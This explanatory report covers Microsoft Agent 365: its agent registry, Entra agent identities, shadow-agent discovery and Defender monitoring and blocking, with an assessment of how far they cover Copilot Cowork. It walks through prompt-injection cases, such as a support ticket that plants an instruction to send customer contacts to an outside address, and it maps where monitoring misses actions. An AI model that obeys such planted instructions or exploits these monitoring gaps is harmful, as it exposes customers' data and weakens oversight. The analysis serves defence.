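In Microsoft's training exercise *Exercise 1*, administrators open the registry entry for an agent called Sales. The entry shows details such as the agent's description, publisher, platform, version, last update date and who can use it. A separate tab lists the agent's permissions, and entries for custom agents can also show their data sources. Permissions and data sources matter most for the forgotten sales agent, because they could reveal its connection to the customer database.

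An entry should also name an owner, whom Microsoft makes responsible for the agent's upkeep and compliance. The admin centre's overview page shows how many agents have no owner. Many administrators can see that number, but only an AI Administrator or Global Administrator can assign a new owner.

An administrator can also block or delete an agent. Microsoft warns that deletion is permanent and removes the agent's files, so blocking is the better first step for an agent that nobody recognises. If the payroll team, for example, depends on it, somebody will complain within a day or two, and the administrator will know who owns it.

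### Agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms

On 1 May, Microsoft released a preview feature that synchronises Agent 365 with Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Bedrock is Amazon's service for building AI applications, and Google's equivalent for agents was formerly called Vertex AI. Without synchronisation, a security team has to check each company's console separately.

Microsoft's June instructions added Salesforce and Databricks to the list of platforms. The administrator chooses a platform and a region, enters credentials, and presses "Sync agents". Agent 365 then requests the list of agents from that platform and adds them to the registry. Microsoft says Amazon and Google agents need no code changes for this. An agent running in a region that no administrator chose would presumably be missing from the registry.

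In June, an administrator had to start each synchronisation by hand, and Microsoft promised schedules for a later release. An agent that a developer created after one synchronisation could therefore be missing until an administrator started the next.

The credentials were a bigger concern. For Bedrock, Microsoft asked for a key to an account that could run and delete agents as well as list them. The right to delete makes sense if administrators will manage agents from the registry, but anyone who stole the key could delete all the company's Bedrock agents. A company that only wants a list should test whether a key with fewer rights is enough.

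Microsoft (2026) announced improvements to this at Ignite on 17 November, including a way to connect supported platforms without a stored key and a wizard that guides administrators through the setup. It also said that once a platform is connected, Agent 365 syncs its agents. This suggests that the manual button may no longer be the only option.

In its April roadmap, Microsoft (2026) planned to make the synchronisation generally available in July. In November it still labelled the expanded version a preview and said that capabilities varied by platform. It's unclear whether the original connections to Amazon and Google have left preview separately.

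Microsoft is also giving synced agents identities in Entra. It started with Bedrock agents and is extending this to agents from Google, Salesforce, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and is due to finish in December. Until then, a Google agent could be in the registry without an Entra identity. Even with one, its rights inside Google Cloud presumably still depend on Google's permission system.

### Unapproved agents on employees' computers

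An employee can also install an agent without telling anyone. OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant) and Claude Code both run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Security teams call such unapproved tools "shadow AI".

In November 2025, Microsoft said that shadow agents would "soon" be in the registry. The first step came in May 2026, when customers in the Frontier programme could see which of their Windows computers had OpenClaw. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced the general release of local agent discovery in Defender on 29 October.

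Defender looks for supported agents on Windows computers that the company has enrolled. Microsoft's June list included command-line tools such as Claude Code, coding programs such as Cursor, and the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a Dark Reading article, says that by November Defender could find 60 types of agent and Microsoft was working towards 65.

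For each agent it finds, Defender shows the computer it runs on, the user and the resources the user's account can reach. It can also list the outside tool servers the agent is set up to use. These details are useful because the agent's name alone isn't enough to judge the risk. Claude Code is a smaller worry on a trainee's laptop than on the computer of someone who runs the company's databases.

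Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. A developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop therefore has a single entry, and using it on a desktop as well adds a second.

A list of known types will catch popular agents but miss one that a developer wrote themselves. It also won't find agents on an employee's private laptop, and Microsoft's June guide covered only Windows. Finding the Claude desktop app doesn't show whether the employee uses Claude Cowork on company files or only asks Claude questions unrelated to work.

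### How an agent gets an identity and loses it

A registry entry describes an agent, while an agent identity is an account in Entra that other systems can check when the agent makes a request. Microsoft calls the system for these accounts Entra Agent ID, and the basic version is available to all Entra customers.

An agent's identity starts with a blueprint, a template that holds the settings for one or more agent identities. Developers can make a blueprint themselves, but Foundry and Copilot Studio create one automatically.

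In Foundry, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and each agent gets its own when the team publishes it. When an agent opens a file during testing, an investigator may therefore be unable to tell from the log which agent it was.

Every new Copilot Studio agent now gets an identity, and companies can't opt out. KBY Technologies found that Microsoft's pages give conflicting start dates for this, May and July. Agents created before May might still use an older kind of identity. In August, Microsoft began letting companies move those agents to the new kind.

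Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, so that an administrator can disable one without stopping the others. The credentials, however, belong to the blueprint, which makes 200 copies much easier to manage. This is another difference from staff, because someone who steals a blueprint's credentials might be able to act as every agent made from it, whereas a stolen employee password gives access to one account.

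The person who creates a blueprint also sets its owner and sponsor. The owner is a technical administrator who manages settings and credentials. The sponsor, according to Microsoft, represents the business and decides whether the agent should keep its access or exist at all. For the ticket agent, the owner might be a developer and the sponsor the head of support. This division doesn't quite match the registry, where Microsoft makes the owner responsible for the agent's lifecycle.

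Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about whether an agent must have a sponsor. In documentation for its China cloud, Microsoft requires at least one for every agent identity. In its general overview, it says that companies can assign sponsors after creating an identity, and describes expiry warnings that go out only "if a sponsor is set". A company should check for agent identities without a sponsor before assuming that somebody is responsible for each one.

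A new identity has very few rights. The company can grant more through an access package, a bundle that can include security group membership, permission to use particular programming interfaces, and administrative roles in Entra. An administrator can assign the package directly, or the sponsor or the agent itself can request it. Requests go to approvers the company has chosen.

The ticket agent might get a package that lets it read the support team's files for six months. As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension. The extension may need a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. This is a good default because a forgotten agent gradually loses its rights. But it only works if the package has an end date, and rights granted in other ways may not have one.

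If the head of support leaves the company, Entra makes that person's manager the sponsor of the ticket agent. This means the agent always has a sponsor, but the manager may never have heard of it. After a few reorganisations, one director could sponsor 40 agents and extend their access without much thought.

When the team no longer needs the agent, the owner or sponsor can disable its identity. Disabling is easy to reverse if something breaks. In Copilot Studio, deleting an agent also deletes its identity, so KBY Technologies advises exporting the audit trail first.

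### An inbox agent and a ticket agent

Microsoft's examples show the two main ways an agent can get access. One agent helps an employee organise their inbox, and another sorts support tickets on its own.

The inbox agent has delegated access, as Cowork does, so it uses the employee's permissions and the company doesn't have to define separate ones for it. If the employee moves from finance to marketing and loses access to the accounts, the agent loses access too.

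The ticket agent runs overnight with nobody signed in, so it has its own credentials and rights, and no employee's permissions limit it. Microsoft warns in its preview guide that such an agent can have access across the whole organisation, for example to read every user's full profile, and that an administrator normally has to consent to this.

Giving an agent its own access rights can also make it safer. The support team could let the ticket agent read only one queue, which is far less than almost any employee can open. An instruction planted in a customer's ticket could then expose little data. But if an administrator gives the agent access to every mailbox because that is easier to set up, the same instruction could do more damage than it would through the inbox agent.

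The difference also matters when investigating an incident. If the ticket agent changes a record, the log can show the agent's own identity. With the inbox agent, as with Cowork, it may be unclear whether the person or the agent acted.

Both kinds of access were generally available in Agent 365 from 1 May, but agents that take part in a team's work with their own access were still in preview. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft has also been previewing Copilot Studio agents with their own user account, mailbox and presence in Teams since October. These agents are closest to Spataro's comparison, since anyone who learns their email address can send them phishing messages.

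### What the figure of 50 million counts

Microsoft reported at Ignite in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. In March, it had told Fortune that tens of millions of agents had appeared in the registry after two months of preview, and that it could see more than 500,000 inside Microsoft. If the March and November figures measure the same thing, many of the 50 million agents may have been in the registry before Agent 365 went on sale.

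The registry total in the admin centre covers every agent in the organisation's catalogue, whether Microsoft, a partner or the organisation made it. It includes agents that only their creator uses, so an experiment that somebody tried once can count the same as a ticket agent that handles 10,000 requests a week. Agents that Microsoft supplies to many customers may also count once for each customer. It's unclear whether Microsoft calculated the 50 million this way, or whether it left out agents that customers have since deleted.

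Microsoft's own agents and those made with its main agent-building tools enter the registry automatically, so a company can have thousands of registered agents before an administrator has looked at any of them. Some will have no owner, so the overview page shows how many there are.

Being in the registry doesn't guarantee that a company can see what an agent does, either. Microsoft's list of partner agents has separate columns for "Registered" and "Observable". Agents synced from Amazon and Google can enter the registry with no development work, but Microsoft's developer guide treats adding observability as a later step.

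The count also leaves out agents that Microsoft hasn't found. A company with 900 registered agents might have 950 or 3,000 in all. If the registered number rises, employees could be building more agents, or Defender could be detecting a type it previously missed. An administrator would learn more from the share of registered agents that have a current sponsor, access that expires, and an owner who can explain what the agent is for.

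## How Agent 365 monitors and restricts agents, and how far this covers Cowork

A planted instruction can hijack an agent even if the agent has a registry entry, a sponsor and its own identity. Agent 365 therefore also records what agents do and can block some of their actions, mostly through Defender, Entra and Purview.

Suppose the support team built the ticket agent in Copilot Studio, and it uses an MCP server to look up customers. A ticket arrives with a planted instruction to collect other customers' contact details and send them to an outside address. The agent works without human approval, so nobody sees an approval dialog.

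### What Defender records

According to Microsoft, the main events that Defender records are InvokeAgent, when a person or another agent calls the agent; InferenceCall, a request to an AI model; and several ExecuteTool events, when the agent uses tools. For the ticket agent, the log should show the model calls, the database search and the attempt to send the results. It can also include the details passed to each tool, so an investigator may be able to see which customers the agent searched for.

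The events go into a Defender table called CloudAppEvents, which analysts search by writing queries. The security company LevelBlue tried this in its lab in June and reported in *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365* that searching the AgentId field alone misses every run started by a person. The field holds the ID of the agent that made the call, so it contains only zeros for those runs.

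### Blocking a tool call before it runs

Defender can check an agent's tool call before the call runs. Microsoft (2026) said in January that Defender evaluates the intent and destination of each action, then allows or blocks it. Defender might allow the ticket agent's database search, which looks like ordinary support work, but block the message to an unknown address.

Whether it blocks anything depends on the company's rules. Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, explained in August that the default rule records suspicious actions but doesn't stop them. To block actions, an administrator has to write a custom rule that names the agents and the types of threat, such as contact with untrusted domains.

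Trent recommends watching the audit results first and then blocking the clearest threats. This is sensible, because a false alarm could stop the support queue overnight. But a company that never starts blocking will record thefts without preventing them.

These rules cover only tool calls that go through Microsoft's Work IQ servers or through MCP servers registered with Agent 365, so they don't apply if a developer connected the ticket agent to the database some other way. Copilot Studio agents also have separate live checks, which a security administrator has to set up with a Power Platform administrator.

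When Defender blocks a Copilot Studio agent's action, it also creates an alert. Microsoft warns that if the company hasn't switched on the Microsoft 365 connector, which feeds activity into Defender, the blocking continues but the alerts don't appear. Defender would then stop the attack on the ticket agent without the company knowing about it.

### Alerts and risk levels after the event

If the message is sent, Defender may still raise an alert in what Microsoft calls "near real time". The alert helps with the investigation, but the contact details have already been sent.

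According to Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation*, three products assess an agent's risk. Defender checks for signs that an attacker has compromised the agent, Entra checks its identity and sign-ins, and Purview checks how it handles sensitive data. An agent that signed in as usual might look normal in Entra but show signs of compromise in Defender.

Entra has a report that lists risky agents. AdminDroid, which sells Microsoft 365 administration software, describes how an administrator can dismiss a risk or end all of an agent's sessions. Both actions depend on somebody reading the report.

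Alternatively, a company can use Conditional Access, Entra's system of access rules, to automatically refuse access to any agent with a high risk level. LevelBlue advises running such a rule in report-only mode first. These rules normally apply when an agent requests a new token, so a hijacked agent may be able to keep working for a while with a token it already has.

Microsoft Mechanics, the company's video series, shows the full response, in which Defender blocks the action and Entra revokes the agent's access. Analysts then search for other agents with similar weaknesses, such as those that run tools with their maker's credentials, and an administrator blocks the risky ones in the registry.

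The first two steps can happen without anyone's involvement. The others need people from at least two teams, who may not know how much the support desk depends on the ticket agent. The agent's sponsor should know, so it's worth calling them before blocking the agent for everyone.

| Control | When it acts | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom rule in Defender | Before a tool call runs | Blocks the call | Preview in June |
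| Defender detection | Soon after the action | Raises an alert | Preview in June |
| Conditional Access | When the agent requests access | Refuses a high-risk agent | Available |
| Entra network controls | When the agent connects to a site or service | Blocks unapproved destinations | Generally available since May |
| Block in the registry | When an administrator decides | Stops people using the agent | Available |
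| Dynamic agent risk | Continuously | Combines the risk signals | Preview since November |

Microsoft announced the preview of dynamic agent risk at Ignite. The feature gives IT and security teams the same continuously updated view of an agent's risk in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, Defender, Entra and Purview. Without it, an administrator might see a healthy ticket agent in Entra while a colleague sees an alert about the same agent in Defender.

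A month earlier, Microsoft had announced features in Microsoft 365 E7 for containing risky agents (Abdo, 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*). These controls score each agent and cut its access as the risk rises, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026). Reducing access gradually should cause less disruption than blocking an agent completely, but a company should find out what raises the score before letting the controls restrict an agent that handles payments.

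### What an agent has to send first

Defender can see what a registered agent does only if the agent reports its actions or uses tools through a point that Microsoft controls.

Developers can add the Agent 365 software development kit (SDK), which makes the agent send a record of its activity, or route the agent's tool calls through the Agent Tooling Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools. Devicebase's *Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), a copy of a Microsoft release note from April, links the SDK to detection and alerts, and the gateway to live blocking. This makes sense because a gateway can block a request before it reaches the tool, while the activity record may arrive after the agent has acted.

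In its June overview of Defender, Microsoft describes broader coverage, with live protection for "all Agent 365-managed agents". Trent's narrower description in August is a safer basis for planning because it specifies which tool calls the rules cover.

Copilot Studio agents send their activity automatically, but the company still has to assign an Agent 365 licence to at least one user and switch on two connectors in Defender. LevelBlue found that an unassigned licence has the same effect as having none.

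In LevelBlue's lab, Microsoft's service accepted an agent's activity data for days while the CloudAppEvents table stayed empty, because one of the connectors was off. LevelBlue also warns that the service can return a success code even when it drops all the data. A security team could easily mistake an empty table for a sign that nothing is wrong, so LevelBlue advises running the agent and checking that its actions appear there.

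Monitoring may start with only one assigned licence, so working monitoring doesn't mean that a company has enough licences. According to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), if an agent is tied to an unlicensed user, its activity isn't entitled to Agent 365's protections and the company is out of compliance.

### Agents on laptops

Defender monitors agents on employees' computers through hooks, which are points where an agent lets outside software inspect what it is doing. Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's response.

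In Microsoft's example, a coding agent opens a project's documentation, which contains a hidden instruction to send a local file to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves. The employee gets a notification, and the security team gets an alert called "Suspicious AI prompt injection".

This protection was also in preview in June. In a setup guide, Appel shows that it is off by default and recommends starting with audit mode. At the time, it supported only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Defender can find many more types of agent, so a company probably can't inspect the actions of every agent it finds.

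Microsoft has cruder options for the rest. In May, it gave Frontier customers policies to block common ways of running OpenClaw. Entra's network controls can limit local agents to approved websites. Companies can also move agents from employees' laptops to Windows 365 for Agents, a set of managed PCs in Microsoft's cloud. In May, this was available only as a preview in the United States.

At Ignite, Microsoft announced controls that can restrict a risky local agent without taking away the employee's access. This is an improvement because the safest response to a hijacked coding agent may otherwise be to lock out the developer too. According to ThreatRoundup, companies can also use a Windows feature called Microsoft Execution Containers to protect approved agents.

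### Other companies' platforms and GitHub Copilot

Control is weaker when another company hosts the agent. For some connected platforms, Agent 365 can now show what somebody asked an agent to do, which tools it used and whether it succeeded. The new Entra identities let administrators apply "supported" access policies and revoke an agent's access. Revoking the identity should keep the agent out of Microsoft 365, but the agent may still be able to reach a database on its own platform.

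LevelBlue's comparison from June shows how uneven the coverage was:

- **Claude Enterprise** could send full activity to Defender through its own connector, which doesn't depend on Agent 365.
- **ChatGPT Enterprise** appeared in Agent 365 only as a data source, though a separate Purview connection could supply audit records.
- **Personal Claude and ChatGPT accounts** left only network records on company computers. These show who used the service and how much data moved, but not the prompts.

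GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, joined the list on 17 November. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* explains that large customers can now stream the assistant's activity into Agent 365. The stream covers agents on GitHub's website, on the command line and in several code editors. Administrators can read prompts, responses and tool calls, and can see extra risk information in Purview and Defender.

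The feature is off until a company sets it up, and only GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can use it. As described, it provides records and doesn't block anything.

KBY Technologies asks who should be able to read those prompts. Developers sometimes paste in customer data or a password while fixing a bug, so the stream creates another store of sensitive material. A company should decide who gets access before turning the stream on.

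### What Agent 365 adds for Cowork

Agent 365 seems to have few documented benefits for a company whose only agent is Cowork. Employees can use Cowork without an Agent 365 licence, and Cowork's main security controls don't depend on one.

Cowork is probably in the Agent 365 registry, because Microsoft's own agents enter automatically and Microsoft called Cowork a "Microsoft-built agent" in a notice to administrators. The other evidence is weaker. An AI-generated answer on Microsoft's help site in April places Cowork under "Agent management" in the admin centre. judeper's *Control 4.15*, a third-party guide from the preview period, treats Cowork as an agent that administrators can deploy and pin there.

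However, Microsoft says that Researcher and Analyst, two research tools in Copilot, "will not fall under any agent-related settings" because they are part of the core chat experience. Cowork may come to be treated the same way, since Microsoft has now combined it with Chat in Copilot's Home. An administrator can check whether agent settings apply to Cowork by searching for it in the registry and seeing which actions are available.

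Cowork acts under the employee's identity, and its activity goes into Microsoft 365's ordinary audit log. Agent 365 supports agents with delegated access, but Microsoft doesn't mention Agent 365 in its June guidance for Cowork administrators, or say there that Cowork has an agent identity.

The connection also appears to have been incomplete in June, because the two Purview pages that left out Cowork's activity are the ones where LevelBlue tells companies to look for their agents. To check, a company with Agent 365 could run a harmless Cowork task and search CloudAppEvents for it. If nothing appears, Defender probably isn't receiving Cowork's activity as agent activity, or one of the connectors is off.

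**Access policies.** The rules for employees' sign-ins should apply to Cowork, because it signs in as the employee. It's much less clear whether a rule against high-risk agents would apply. If Cowork has no agent identity of its own, Entra has no separate agent to mark as risky.

This would be a problem if a planted instruction hijacked one employee's Cowork task. Blocking Cowork in the registry would stop it for the whole company, while disabling the employee's account would lock the employee out as well. The best response would be to stop Cowork only for that employee, as Microsoft says its new controls can do for local agents. An administrator could remove the employee from the group allowed to use Cowork, but Microsoft doesn't say whether this ends a running task. The employee can also press Cancel if they notice the hijacking.

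Defender's live-blocking rules cover tool calls through Work IQ servers, and Cowork uses Work IQ to find emails and files. If Cowork uses the same servers, Defender might be able to inspect some of its actions. Microsoft doesn't confirm this in its Cowork guidance or list Cowork among the agents with extra Defender protection. Entra's network controls for agents cover Copilot Studio and employees' devices, so they don't obviously apply to Cowork's sandbox either.

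Permissions, approval dialogs, the audit log and the settings for models, plugins and browser use work without an Agent 365 licence. Purview's labels and data loss prevention also work without one, although some features need E5. Microsoft tells administrators to deploy Cowork with "standard Copilot governance tools".

Microsoft also gives every business cloud customer a basic version of Agent 365, which includes agent identities, the inventory, simple usage figures and core administrative actions, so a company can check Cowork's registry entry without paying extra. The paid licence adds threat detection, governance policies and data security controls.

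Agent 365 may be more useful for controlling costs. In his Ignite post, Spataro presented the expanded product as a way to be smarter about spending on AI. Controlling costs could well matter to a company with a large Cowork bill, but it wouldn't prevent an email from going to the wrong auditor.

### Evidence that it works

No one seems to have published an independent test of how many attacks Agent 365 detects or how often it blocks legitimate work, or an account of a real attack that it stopped or missed. The product has been on sale for only seven months, so the lack of such reports isn't strong evidence of how well it works.

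Microsoft has published praise for Agent 365 from customers. The technology chief of Avanade, a consultancy, said that it "significantly reduces operational and security risk". NTT DATA's head of AI said that it helps the company manage agents with confidence. Neither gave any figures, and Avanade is not a neutral source, since Microsoft founded it with Accenture.

LevelBlue's account is more useful because it includes things that went wrong. But LevelBlue sells security services for Microsoft's products. It also tested whether activity reaches the logs, not whether Defender would stop an attack on an agent.

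A company could do that itself by giving a test agent access to invented customer records and sending it 50 tickets, some with planted instructions. It could then count how many attacks Defender blocked and how many it only recorded, and measure how long the alerts took. Running the same test with ordinary tickets would show how often Defender interferes with real work.

### Cost, dependence and partial coverage

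The complaint about cost has become stronger since the launch. At a Microsoft event in March, a customer asked why a product built on existing tools needed "another license model". Microsoft (2026) replied that Agent 365 gives IT and security teams control over the agents employees use, and that only users of certain agents need a licence.

On 1 July, Microsoft moved Defender's protection for Copilot Studio and Foundry agents into Agent 365, and customers without a suitable licence lost these features. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that the change increased costs because companies now had to license Agent 365 to get comparable features.

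Some customers have to pay for more than the $15 per user. Topedia's *New licensing prerequisites for Agent 365* reports that large companies have also needed Microsoft 365 E5 since 1 June. Microsoft says this is because Agent 365 relies on the technology in E5. According to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), Agent 365 licences have included both of those Entra features since July.

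Advania, an IT services company, questioned during the preview whether Agent 365 had any unique capabilities or was mostly a single view of Entra, Defender and Purview. Microsoft doesn't really deny this, and *Security as the core primitive* (Oberoi, 2025) presents the reuse of those tools as an advantage. That argument is convincing for a company that already has E5 and trained staff, but much less so for one that uses another supplier's security tools.

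It also increases a company's dependence on Microsoft, which may already supply its email, its files and many of its agents. With Agent 365, Microsoft supplies the agents' identities, their activity records and the system used to assess whether they are dangerous. Microsoft points to its support for agents from other vendors, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That support is useful, but connecting those agents also makes their security more dependent on Microsoft.

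The most practical criticism of Agent 365 is that its coverage is partial, because a company can pay for it and still have agents that Defender can't block. Microsoft has been closing these gaps quickly, often with preview features. Before paying for several thousand licences, a company should list its ten most important agents and ask Microsoft whether Defender can record and block each one's actions today. If Cowork is on the list, the company should get the answer in writing.
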